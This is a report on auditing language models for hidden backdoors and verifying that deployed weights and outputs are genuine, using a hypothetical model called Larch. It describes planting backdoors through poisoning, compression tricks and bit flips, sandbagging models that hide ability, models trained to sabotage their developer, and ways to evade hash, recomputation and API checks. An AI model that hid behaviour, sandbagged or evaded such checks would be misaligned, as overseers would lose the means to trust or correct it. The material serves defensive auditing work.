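### Training a copy to reveal hidden behaviour

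Kane and colleagues test for hidden behaviour by training the model further. The tester chooses a suspected behaviour, writes a few hundred blatant examples of it, and trains a copy of the model on them, letting only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it more readily than one that doesn't. The tester divides the score after this limited training by the score after unrestricted training, so a result of 1 means the two were equally effective.

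They first made five pairs of models, one with a hidden behaviour and one without. They could not tell the two apart using ten ways of prompting, with 100 answers per model for each. When 5% of the weights could change, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly in all five pairs. For Qwen3.6, the ratio was 0.64 for false claims of having run code. It was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large-scale search had found in that model.

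The tester must guess the hidden behaviour but doesn't need to know its trigger. If the share of weights trained is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, a clean model learns the behaviour as well as one that already has it. One of the five planted behaviours, doing only part of a task, was hard to teach even to the model that already had it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

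Training also helped the auditors in the sandbagging game. Training on a single correct demonstration was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training mainly as a precaution, to remove any sandbagging whether or not the developer has detected it.

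### Whether a capable attacker would choose these behaviours

Most planted behaviours do not closely resemble a serious attack. AuditBench's include flattery, increasing cheerfulness and defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Two are closer to what a foreign state might want: a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and a habit of writing scoring code with exploitable flaws. The fixed phrases in Microsoft's and Anthropic's experiments resemble only the simplest backdoors. The sandbagging game is the most realistic in one respect, because the people who made its models were trying to defeat the auditors, but those models hid their ability and did not serve anyone's interests. Detection rates in these studies probably overstate how often the same tests would catch a well-funded attacker.

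Anthropic's own exercises support this view. In one, an automated audit identified seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had given to an older Claude model through its instructions. In another, a person working with an AI agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained those three models to conceal what they were doing. Anthropic concludes that its methods catch at least a large majority of the behaviours it studied in models weaker than its current ones.

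The same document reports that Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous, consistently pursued goals in Claude Opus 4.6, but it makes no such claim about backdoors. Anthropic expects narrow backdoors created by deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", and it knows of no way to completely rule out bad behaviour in untested situations.

### A mathematical limit on detection

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

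Suppose honest training produces a model *h* that answers 1 or −1, and dishonest training produces a model *g* and a key. With the key, the firm can turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x*′ for which *g*(*x*′) = −*g*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *g* from *h* noticeably better than guessing.

If the bank can only submit inputs and read answers, this is possible for any such model. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature, in which case the bank can't find even one input on which the two models disagree. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the proof needs only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography makes the same assumption.

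The other proof holds even if the bank can see the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model, including a network with a single hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. The dishonest firm uses the agreed procedure and data, and cheats only in its choice of random numbers.

This second proof doesn't apply to Larch. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof requires a single layer with weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas a trained language model has many layers and its weights follow no known formula. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to any training procedure that ends with a step called obfuscation, but the cryptographic tool for that step is still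 impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that several other backdoor designs have evaded selected defences but haven't been proven to evade all of them.

The theorem also has limited bearing on data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would not meet their stricter definition of undetectability, because known methods can find statistical traces of it. Anthropic's warning about such backdoors applies to today's tests, and better ones may be possible.

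The cheating in the second proof depends on the random numbers, so one remedy is to stop the trainer from choosing them. Larch's company could take its random seed from a public lottery draw held after it had fixed its code and data, and an auditor could repeat part of the training to check that the company had used that seed. This works only if the training procedure is standard, because a firm that designs its own procedure has other ways to cheat. Goldwasser and colleagues also considered training the model a little further, but showed that some of their backdoors would survive this. Adding random noise to the inputs can help, provided the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

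Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, and a backdoor makes it answer 20 + 30 wrongly. The user picks a random number, say 47, and asks for 20 + 47, which is 67, and 30 − 47, which wraps round to 83. The user then asks for 67 + 83 and gets the right answer, 50, without submitting 20 + 30. If the program is right on most inputs, repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

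The method requires the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern. Nobody knows of such a pattern for good answers to customers' questions, so the method can't yet clean a model like Larch. The same paper describes work by Christiano and colleagues (2024), who treat defence as a game between an attacker and a defender and prove that the defender can succeed in some cases but not in others.

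### How to word a clean result

No test can support the statement "Larch has no backdoors". The company can report what its testers did and how often the same tests find backdoors that are known to be there. To measure this, a separate team plants backdoors in some copies of Larch, leaves others clean, and gives them all to the testers without saying which are which. The published result might read:

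> In September 2026, four testers spent 400 hours examining Larch 1.0 and both compressed releases. They had the weights, the earlier checkpoints and the training data, and they could train copies. They ran behavioural audits, a trigger search, activation probes and comparisons between versions, and found no unapproved behaviour. In a blind trial, the same tests found 9 of 12 planted backdoors that respond to a fixed phrase and 3 of 8 that respond to a topic. They also flagged 1 of 10 clean copies. We did not test languages other than English, conversations of more than 50 turns, or versions that customers have fine-tuned. A well-funded attacker might use a kind of backdoor that we did not plant.

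Reporting the two kinds of backdoor separately shows how weak the tests are at detecting topic triggers, which a combined figure of 12 out of 20 would hide. The samples are also small. Finding 3 of 8 is consistent with a true detection rate between about 14% and 69%, and even 10 out of 10 would be consistent with a rate as low as 74%. Taylor and colleagues declined to estimate any detection rate from ten models and one team of auditors.

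Suppose a reader thought it 5% likely that Larch had a backdoor that responds to a topic. Taking the trial's figures at face value, a clean result lowers that to about 3.5%. For a backdoor that responds to a fixed phrase, a clean result lowers the same 5% to about 1.4%. If the tests had flagged Larch, the probability of a topic backdoor would have risen only to about 16%, because the tests sometimes flag clean copies too. The company should respond to a flag by investigating further, and shouldn't announce an attack on that evidence alone.

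The testers should write a list of their tests before they start and report the outcome of each one. Otherwise, the company could leave out a test that gave an awkward result and describe the rest as its full programme.

The blind trial also leaves the company with 20 backdoored copies of Larch, and an attacker could replace the real model with one of them. The company should keep these copies away from the release system, never sign them with the release key, and record their hashes so that its servers can block them from loading.

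## Verifying the model that is running

Once Larch has passed its tests, the company deploys the signed 8-bit version. Larch answers customers using weights held in the memory of rented GPUs, and an attack, a fault or a routine conversion can make those weights differ from the signed ones.

### From the registry to the GPU

The 8-bit version takes up 500 gigabytes and each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each running copy of Larch is split across eight GPUs, with 62.5 gigabytes on each. The files start in the company's registry, its store of approved releases, and go through five steps.

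| Step | How the model can change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the signature | Somebody disables the check, or the server reuses an old result | Signer, manifest hash and time of the check |
| Load the files | Another program edits the weights in the server's main memory | Hash of the bytes the loader actually read |
| Convert or compress | A malicious or faulty converter alters them | Converter's version and settings; hash of the result |
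| Distribute to the GPUs | A slice changes on the way, or comes from another version | Hash of each slice in GPU memory |
| Serve requests | Bit errors; a swapped model, adapter or prompt | Repeated hashes of everything in use; a sample of outputs |

Hashing a large model is slow, so companies often store the result of a check and reuse it. Spoczynski and Melara warn that a stored result can be out of date if somebody has changed the weights since the check.

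The signature can't directly verify the weights after conversion. Serving software often merges or rearranges tables of weights to suit a particular GPU, so the bytes in memory don't match the signed file even when nothing is wrong. The company can solve this by converting Larch once on an isolated build machine, repeating the conversion on another, and signing the result along with a hash for each of the eight slices. It needs a separate set of hashes for each type of GPU it uses.

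Compression can also bring out behaviour that tests of the original would miss. It rounds the weights, so if the compressed format has steps of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich exploited this by training a model to write insecure code and then adjusting its weights within such ranges until the uncompressed model behaved well. Compressing the model brought the insecure code back. The company should therefore run its behavioural tests on the compressed weights too.

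In many clusters, weights travel directly from one GPU to another, so a check on the main processor misses them. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing each slice of the weights on the GPU that holds it, which would cover these transfers. Reading alone takes about 21 milliseconds per slice at 3 terabytes a second, the top memory speed they cite, so frequent checks are feasible. One example in their paper repeats the check every 30 seconds. An attacker could still swap the weights for ten seconds between two checks without being detected, and one who controlled the whole server could hash a clean copy while serving answers from another. Remote attestation makes this harder, except for someone who can physically open the machine.

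The hashes must also cover more than the weights. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes six kinds of tampering with a deployed system, five of which leave the model unchanged and alter the prompt, tools, retrieved documents, software libraries or processing of the answer. A test that only identifies the model can't detect those five. In the main experiment, ordinary evaluation accepted 88.6% of results from tampered systems and 97.6% from clean ones. A check of each system's identity passed none of the tampered ones.

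A software bug can degrade a model's answers even when every file is intact. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes one that Anthropic disclosed that year. For weeks, the bug stopped Anthropic's serving software from choosing the most likely tokens, and the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

### Bit errors in GPU memory

If a slice in memory has the wrong hash, the cause may be a physical fault. Memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, and a worn cell or a stray particle can flip the bit. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It attributed 72 of them to GPU memory and six to silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error.

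The damage depends on which bit flips. In FP16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.0005. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent, the part that sets the number's scale, turns 0.5 into 32,768. In an 8-bit integer format, one flip changes a weight by at most about half the format's range. But these formats also store scaling factors, often in 16 bits, and a flip in a scaling factor can corrupt every weight that uses it.

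An attacker can also cause bit flips deliberately. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of memory so often that it disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUHammer, the first such attack on the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. On an A6000, a workstation GPU, flipping one well-chosen bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, so Larch's company can prevent most such attacks by not sharing its GPUs with strangers.

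Anyone would notice sabotage that made a model's accuracy collapse. Planting a backdoor with bit flips takes more of them and much more control over where they occur. In 2020, researchers at Arizona State University simulated planting a backdoor in an image-recognition model by flipping 84 bits out of 88 million. With the trigger present, the model put 92% of test images in the class the attacker had chosen. GPUHammer produced only eight flips in total, and the attacker couldn't freely choose their locations.

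Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each group of data bits. The usual scheme corrects one wrong bit in a group and detects two. It would have corrected the GPUHammer flips, and NVIDIA responded to the attack by advising customers to turn on error correction. On the A6000, this slows some AI work by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of the memory. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 normally have it on. Three or more errors in one group can go undetected, as researchers at VU Amsterdam showed in 2018 on ordinary server memory.

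Error correction doesn't detect an intruder who overwrites weights normally, because the memory calculates new check bits for the new values. It also doesn't catch arithmetic errors in the processor, but the company can check for those by running the same calculation on two GPUs. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) reports that two cards of the same model gave bit-for-bit identical matrix products at every size and precision tested, so any disagreement points to a fault. The company should also log how many errors each GPU corrects, since a sudden rise on one GPU may mean that it is failing or under attack.

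### Recomputing a sample of outputs

Hashing checks what is in memory, while inference verification checks the answers themselves:

1. For each response, the server logs everything the model read, the settings, the random seed, the tokens it produced and the version of Larch it claims to have used.
2. The server commits to the log by sending a hash of it elsewhere. A verifier then picks responses at random, using numbers the server could not have predicted.
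3. On a separate machine, the verifier loads the weights from the registry, checks their signature, and runs the model on the request and response together.
4. The verifier compares the recomputed results with the logged ones and investigates any difference too large to be rounding.

Recomputing a response takes less time than generating it because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often three to five times as fast.

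The comparison is difficult because the order of additions affects rounding, as it does in training. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with no randomness in the choice of words, and produced 80 different answers.

Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for this. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The serving software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier uses the same seed, the noise is identical, so any disagreement must come from the scores. Suppose Larch's server chose "reject". If the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "approve" and 7.30 for "reject", rounding could easily have reversed the order. If its total for "reject" were 4.10, the gap of 3.21 would suggest different weights. Token-DiFR limits the effect of extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many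 tokens, and compares the result with averages from trusted machines.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. On honest machines, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They measured detection with AUC, which is the same as the AUROC score used for activation probes (1 is perfect). They counted only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. With 300 tokens of output, Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 at detecting a model compressed to 4 bits. Detecting a compressed cache, the working memory a model builds as it reads, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

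The method was less reliable with the largest model when the honest machines included several types of GPU. The combined differences among these machines hid a small change in the randomness setting and a bug that affected 1% of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also left one honest program out of the main comparison because it differed from the others about as much as the compressed cache did. Every new type of machine a company approves can therefore make small attacks easier to hide.

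These tests used compressed models, wrong settings and bugs, but not a backdoored copy that behaves normally until it encounters a trigger. The tokens from such a copy could match Larch's almost perfectly on ordinary requests. A harmful answer produced by the trigger should have a very low probability under the real weights, but a verifier could detect this only if it happened to check that response.

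### Compact fingerprints of activations

Tokens carry little information about which model produced them, because two slightly different models usually choose the same one. Activations differ even when the tokens match, but storing all of them would take far too much space. TOPLOC, introduced in 2025, keeps only the 128 largest values from the model's last layer and encodes them compactly. Its developers reported 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and no false positives or negatives in their own tests. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC fails to detect small changes, such as compression, when it uses its single threshold for all models, but detects them when the verifier sets a threshold for each case.

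The alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that the server and verifier share. This shrinks each activation vector from thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving the distances between vectors. It detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. For the harder case of a compressed cache, the table below gives the storage each method needed to reach an AUC of 0.999.

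| Model and machines | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same GPU type for server and verifier | 0.31 bytes per token | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same GPU type | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different GPU types | 7.25 | 32 |

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a system that stores the scores used to choose each token, at about a kilobyte per token. If Larch writes a million 600-token responses a day, the system stores about 600 gigabytes daily, compared with less than 5 gigabytes for Activation-DiFR in the hardest case above. The server can delete the records after a set period if nobody asks for an audit.

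An attacker could get past a fingerprint check by writing any text, running the real Larch over it and submitting the genuine fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues reply that this costs as much as using the real model, so a company trying to save money gains nothing. A saboteur has a different aim, so Larch's company should also use Token-DiFR, which checks how the server chose each token.

### Exact recomputation

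An attacker can hide tampering within a tolerance, so several groups have tried to remove it. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most serving software already gives identical results if the verifier knows enough about the conditions. The record has to include the GPU type, the exact weights, how the company split the model across GPUs, the software versions, and the number of requests the GPU processed together at each step.

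Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values from part of a small model, bit for bit. He estimates that recomputing 3,200 conversations a day from a much bigger model would take about three large processors, before accounting for the work of imitating the GPUs, which would multiply that number by at least ten. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most leading systems are of this type.

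The exceptions are programs in which parallel threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found such programs in software for some compressed models, so Larch's company should check its own 8-bit software before relying on exact comparison.

Another approach is to make the results repeatable. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two H100 machines with identical software, in which every hash matched. Results from an older type of GPU differed slightly, so the verifier needs the same type as the server. Fixing the order of additions reduced speed by about 20% in an earlier system that Cankaya cites, though the Chinese company DeepSeek says its version loses very little speed. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the slowdown by recalculating only the steps where the top two tokens nearly tie, which was 15% to 19% of steps for two models. It has worked only with random token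 selection switched off.

### Signed outputs and cryptographic proofs

Signing a response takes a tiny fraction of a second. The signature shows that nobody changed the response after a particular server signed it, but a server running the wrong weights can also produce a valid signature. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is a statement by the party the customer wants to check.

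A zero-knowledge proof that a response follows from the committed weights avoids this problem. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that one system, zkLLM, took 48 seconds to prove a calculation on 2,048 tokens with a 7-billion-weight model, 249 times as long as the calculation itself. For 1,024 tokens, the proof took 341 times as long as the calculation. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer from a larger model, but it is based on proving each token separately, which is unnecessary once the text is complete.

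A system by Song, an independent researcher, works with the real model's arithmetic instead of the whole-number version that such proofs normally use. It saves time by proving only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation. For a model with only 0.6 billion weights, Song reports a proof that takes 450 seconds to make and about 10 milliseconds to check.

At the default settings, Song's system tolerates wrong results in just under half of the computation, or violations of the sampling rule in just under half of the tokens. That limit is reasonable for catching a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who changes "approve" to "reject". Song lists small changes to output tokens among the attacks the system doesn't cover. Lowering the limit to 10% would make each proof require about 6.6 times the resources and would still allow that change.

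*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method for proving the computation of a random selection of a model's layers, for models with up to 70 billion weights. The method also ties the proof to the public prompt and answer, so nobody can change the answer afterwards. If the proof covers 20 of a model's 80 layers, an attacker who altered one layer would have a 75% chance of escaping each check.

| Method | Cost | Reported accuracy | What the verifier needs or must trust |
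|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation with a tolerance (Token-DiFR) | One fast pass over each sampled response | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit compression after 300 tokens | Trusted weights, the full conversation and the seed |
| Exact recomputation (Cankaya) | The same, plus a record of conditions | No wrong bits in tests of a small model | The same, and a matching GPU or an accurate imitation |
| Activation fingerprints (Activation-DiFR) | The same, plus about 0.3 to 7 bytes stored per token | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit compression after two tokens | Trusted weights and the full conversation |
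| Signed outputs | Almost nothing | Detect any change after signing, and none before | The server that signs |
| Cryptographic proof (zkLLM) | About 250 to 340 times the original calculation | A false proof is practically impossible | The cryptography and the commitment to the weights |

Larch's company already has the weights, so it gains little from computationally intensive proofs in its own checks. It can sign every response, store a small fingerprint with each, and recompute a random sample. The team that recomputes needs its own verified copy of the weights, because if an attacker replaced both copies, every comparison would succeed.

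### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic set a goal of building such a system by 30 September 2026. It was worried that very sophisticated attackers might change its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals. It originally called the technique "provable inference" and described it as a way to sign outputs so that people could attribute them to a particular set of weights.

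On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it was running a prototype in its production service to test whether the model's outputs were generated with the intended weights. While developing the prototype, the company also began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". Anthropic now calls the technique "inference verification" because the old name suggested only one method of protecting the stream of tokens, and it thinks several can work.

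This is a significant step, since most published tests used small open-weight models in a laboratory. The glitch suggests that signing can reveal accidental corruption in a real service. It is much weaker evidence about whether the prototype would detect substituted weights, because Anthropic says the signing caught the glitch.

Anthropic did not publish how the prototype works, what share of responses it checks, how large a difference it tolerates, what it costs, or how often it misses a substitution or raises a false alarm. It also didn't explain what the glitch was or how it established that the cause was harmless. An Anthropic employee co-wrote *DiFR*, but that doesn't show that the prototype uses the paper's method. Anthropic's most useful addition would be a test in which a separate team secretly serves some responses from altered weights and counts how many the prototype catches.

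### How many responses to check

Suppose an attacker replaces Larch with another model for 0.1% of responses, and each check detects a substituted response 90% of the time. A check of one random response then has a probability of 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.0009, of exposing the attack. The probability that 5,000 checks all miss it is (1 − 0.0009)^5000, or about 1%, so the company has about a 99% chance of catching it. This number of checks is enough whether Larch produces a million responses a day or a billion.

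The 90% figure depends on the type of substitution. Token-DiFR can detect a 4-bit model from a 600-token response, but usually needs a longer one to detect a compressed cache. Combining responses gives the verifier more tokens, but if only one response in a thousand is substituted, averaging will hide it.

If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, the 5,000 checks produce about 50 false alarms and four or five real detections. The company can tell them apart by recomputing the flagged responses exactly on the same type of GPU.

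Targeted substitution lowers the 99% chance of detection far more. An attacker who wants to influence one bank might substitute only 20 of the day's million responses. The same 5,000 checks would then have a 9% chance of catching at least one of them, or 0.45% if the attacker substituted only one response. To have a 99% chance of catching at least one of the 20, the company would have to check about 23% of all responses, or 230,000 a day.

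The company can do better by concentrating checks on the customers and uses that matter most. If the bank sends 2,000 requests a day, checking 500 of them gives about a 99% chance of catching the attack. The company's 5,000 checks are enough for only ten such customers, so it should also vary which customers it chooses and keep the choice secret. It should spread some checks across all servers, times of day and settings. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could use the right model only for requests with random token choice switched off, because those responses are easiest for outsiders to check.

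The sample also has to be drawn from all the responses the service sends. An attacker who can keep a response out of the log doesn't need to fool the verifier, so the company should compare the number of tokens it logs with the number it bills. Some customers forbid the company to keep their conversations, and a verifier can't recompute a response without the text. Anthropic offers such terms to many customers. For these customers, a company could choose responses at random as soon as the server has committed to them, recompute them immediately, and keep only the result of the check.

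## Detecting unannounced changes and responding to them

Customers of the hosted Larch can't recompute its answers because they don't have the weights. They can still notice that it has started to answer differently. The company needs to watch for this too, because it checks only a sample of responses and a fault may lie in something it doesn't measure. Four kinds of evidence help after release:

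- Fixed test prompts, sent every hour or day, show whether the answers to the same questions have changed. They reveal little about other kinds of request.
- Comparisons of large samples of answers can show shifts in wording that a count of correct answers would miss.
- Logs of the prompts and settings in use show what changed and when, but usually only the company can see them.
- Reports from users cover situations that no tester thought of, though the company has to tell them apart from everyday complaints.

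### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a bank scores Larch on a set of questions and wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87%. With 100 questions, a difference of three points often arises by chance. The number of questions needed in each sample is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.90 and *p*₂ is 0.87. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting rises as well as falls, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The result is about 1,770 questions before the suspected change and another 1,770 after it.

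The bank needs fewer questions if it asks the same ones both times. If 4% of the answers went from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 430 questions would be enough, because the bank can ignore the questions whose result stayed the same.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An hourly test that wrongly raises an alarm 1% of the time does so about seven times a month, and staff would soon stop investigating. If the bank waited for two alarms in a row, false alarms would trigger an investigation only about once every 14 months, provided the tests were independent. However, the bank would notice a real change at least an hour later. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as this trade-off between rare false alarms and quick detection.

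A single overall score can miss a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested models that researchers had deliberately changed by known amounts. Only some traits had changed, so an average over all the measured traits would have hidden the result. Letting a model reason for a few hundred tokens before answering also hid most of the change. The bank should therefore score each topic separately and test with the reasoning settings it uses in practice. It must also allow for the extra comparisons, since testing 20 topics at a 5% error rate gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

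### Comparing samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test in which the user compares answers from a hosted model with answers from a trusted reference, without marking any right or wrong. The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers from the same model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, for both the reference and the hosted model. If an answer from the reference and one from the hosted model also match at 12 on average, the distance between the models is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12, or 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 6. To check whether chance could explain this distance, the user repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates it.

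With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected about three-quarters of the changes that Gao and colleagues made by compressing a model or adding a hidden watermark to its text (median power 77.4%). It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the flagged versions differed from Meta's published weights as much as an entirely different model would. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which could be compression, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting.

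Larch's customers have no trusted copy of the hosted version to compare it with, and the 4-bit download's answers would differ slightly. But the bank can collect the hosted version's answers on the first day and compare later answers with them.

The test works badly when a provider substitutes only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from an 8-bit version of a model with answers from the original. When 20% came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the mixture no more often than it would have by chance. On smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the compressed version. Asking a model for its name doesn't help either, because a provider can put a false name in the system prompt.

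Partial substitution saves a dishonest provider money, and some resellers go further. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that charged the official GPT-5 price for answers that matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for partial substitution. Honest hosts choose different temperatures (how randomly the model picks words), default prompts and repetition penalties, but these choices shift all the answers together, while a substitute model affects only the answers it writes. The test therefore scores how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch as a whole looks normal, and counts the answers that still stand out.

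With 200 requests, the test caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Its highest false-alarm rate across 26 apparently honest services was 6.9%. Model equality testing, adapted to allow for the same range of honest settings, never caught 10% substitution in the two combinations where the company tried it.

However, the new test almost always missed an older release of Alibaba's Qwen when it came from its developer's own platform and gave longer answers. In that case, the test never caught 10% substitution and caught 25% substitution only 7% of the time. It caught the same release from another provider much more often. The tester also needs the claimed model's weights, so the bank couldn't use the test on the hosted Larch.

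### Token probabilities and near-ties

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, which gives much more information than the text alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities. The values vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average them over several requests and compare the averages with earlier ones.

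They tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small models. It had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing. The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the method's stronger advantage is its price. At GPT-4.1's rates, hourly testing for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for model equality testing.

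The method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Training usually shifts probabilities on unrelated prompts too, so the method can help detect backdoors planted after release even if the tester doesn't know the trigger. It can't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start. Small adapters were hard to detect because they change the model much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

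Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about some of these. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

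*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the first token of each answer. The method involves finding prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely first token. Even with random sampling turned off, tiny variations in the calculation make the model return sometimes one and sometimes the other. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, so the model returns only one of them. Suppose Larch splits evenly between "yes" and "no" on five such prompts and the bank asks each one three times. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that each prompt gets the same answer all three times is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

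This method, B3IT, reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year on models with up to 9 billion weights. In 23 days of daily tests on 53 live services, it found eight lasting changes. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. The other changes were not directly confirmed in this way.

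| Method | What the tester needs | Reported detection | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | About 250 answers from each source | Median power of 77.4% | Partial substitution |
| API-TAIL | 200 answers and the claimed model's weights | At least 69% power in 13 of 16 cases at 10% substitution | Missed one substitute almost entirely |
| Log-probability tracking | A service that returns probabilities | AUC of 0.915 | Small adapters |
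| B3IT | Prompts with tied answers | AUC of 0.9 | Found no suitable prompts on 22% of services |

A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the right model. According to *AgentProv* (2026), this works on any prompt the provider has prepared for, but not on prompts it has never seen. The bank could collect reference answers to 1,000 prompts on the first day, then send a different 20 of them each month, mixed in with its ordinary requests. It could compare each new answer with the earlier one, and the provider would see each prompt only twice.

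### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether 500 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model much worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that can't identify primes scores 100% if it always answers "prime" and 0% if it always answers "not prime". They argued that the study showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability.

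The revised version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) added 500 numbers that were not prime to a test that had used only primes. On the expanded test, accuracy fell from 84% for the March version of the model to 51% for the June version. If the scores on the primes stayed the same, the March version got about 70% of the added numbers right and the June version nearly all of them, so by June the model was answering "not prime" to almost everything. The model's behavior had changed, but the primes-only test greatly exaggerated the effect on accuracy.

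The change wasn't secret either, because the researchers had compared two openly different versions. An opinion piece in Business Today in October 2026 still described the fall from 84% to 51% as a silent change and said there was no way to select a version. Before reporting an unannounced change, a tester should check whether the version name changed too.

### Anthropic's three faults

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that served the model.

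| Fault | Started | Models affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler bug in choosing tokens | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back from 4 September |

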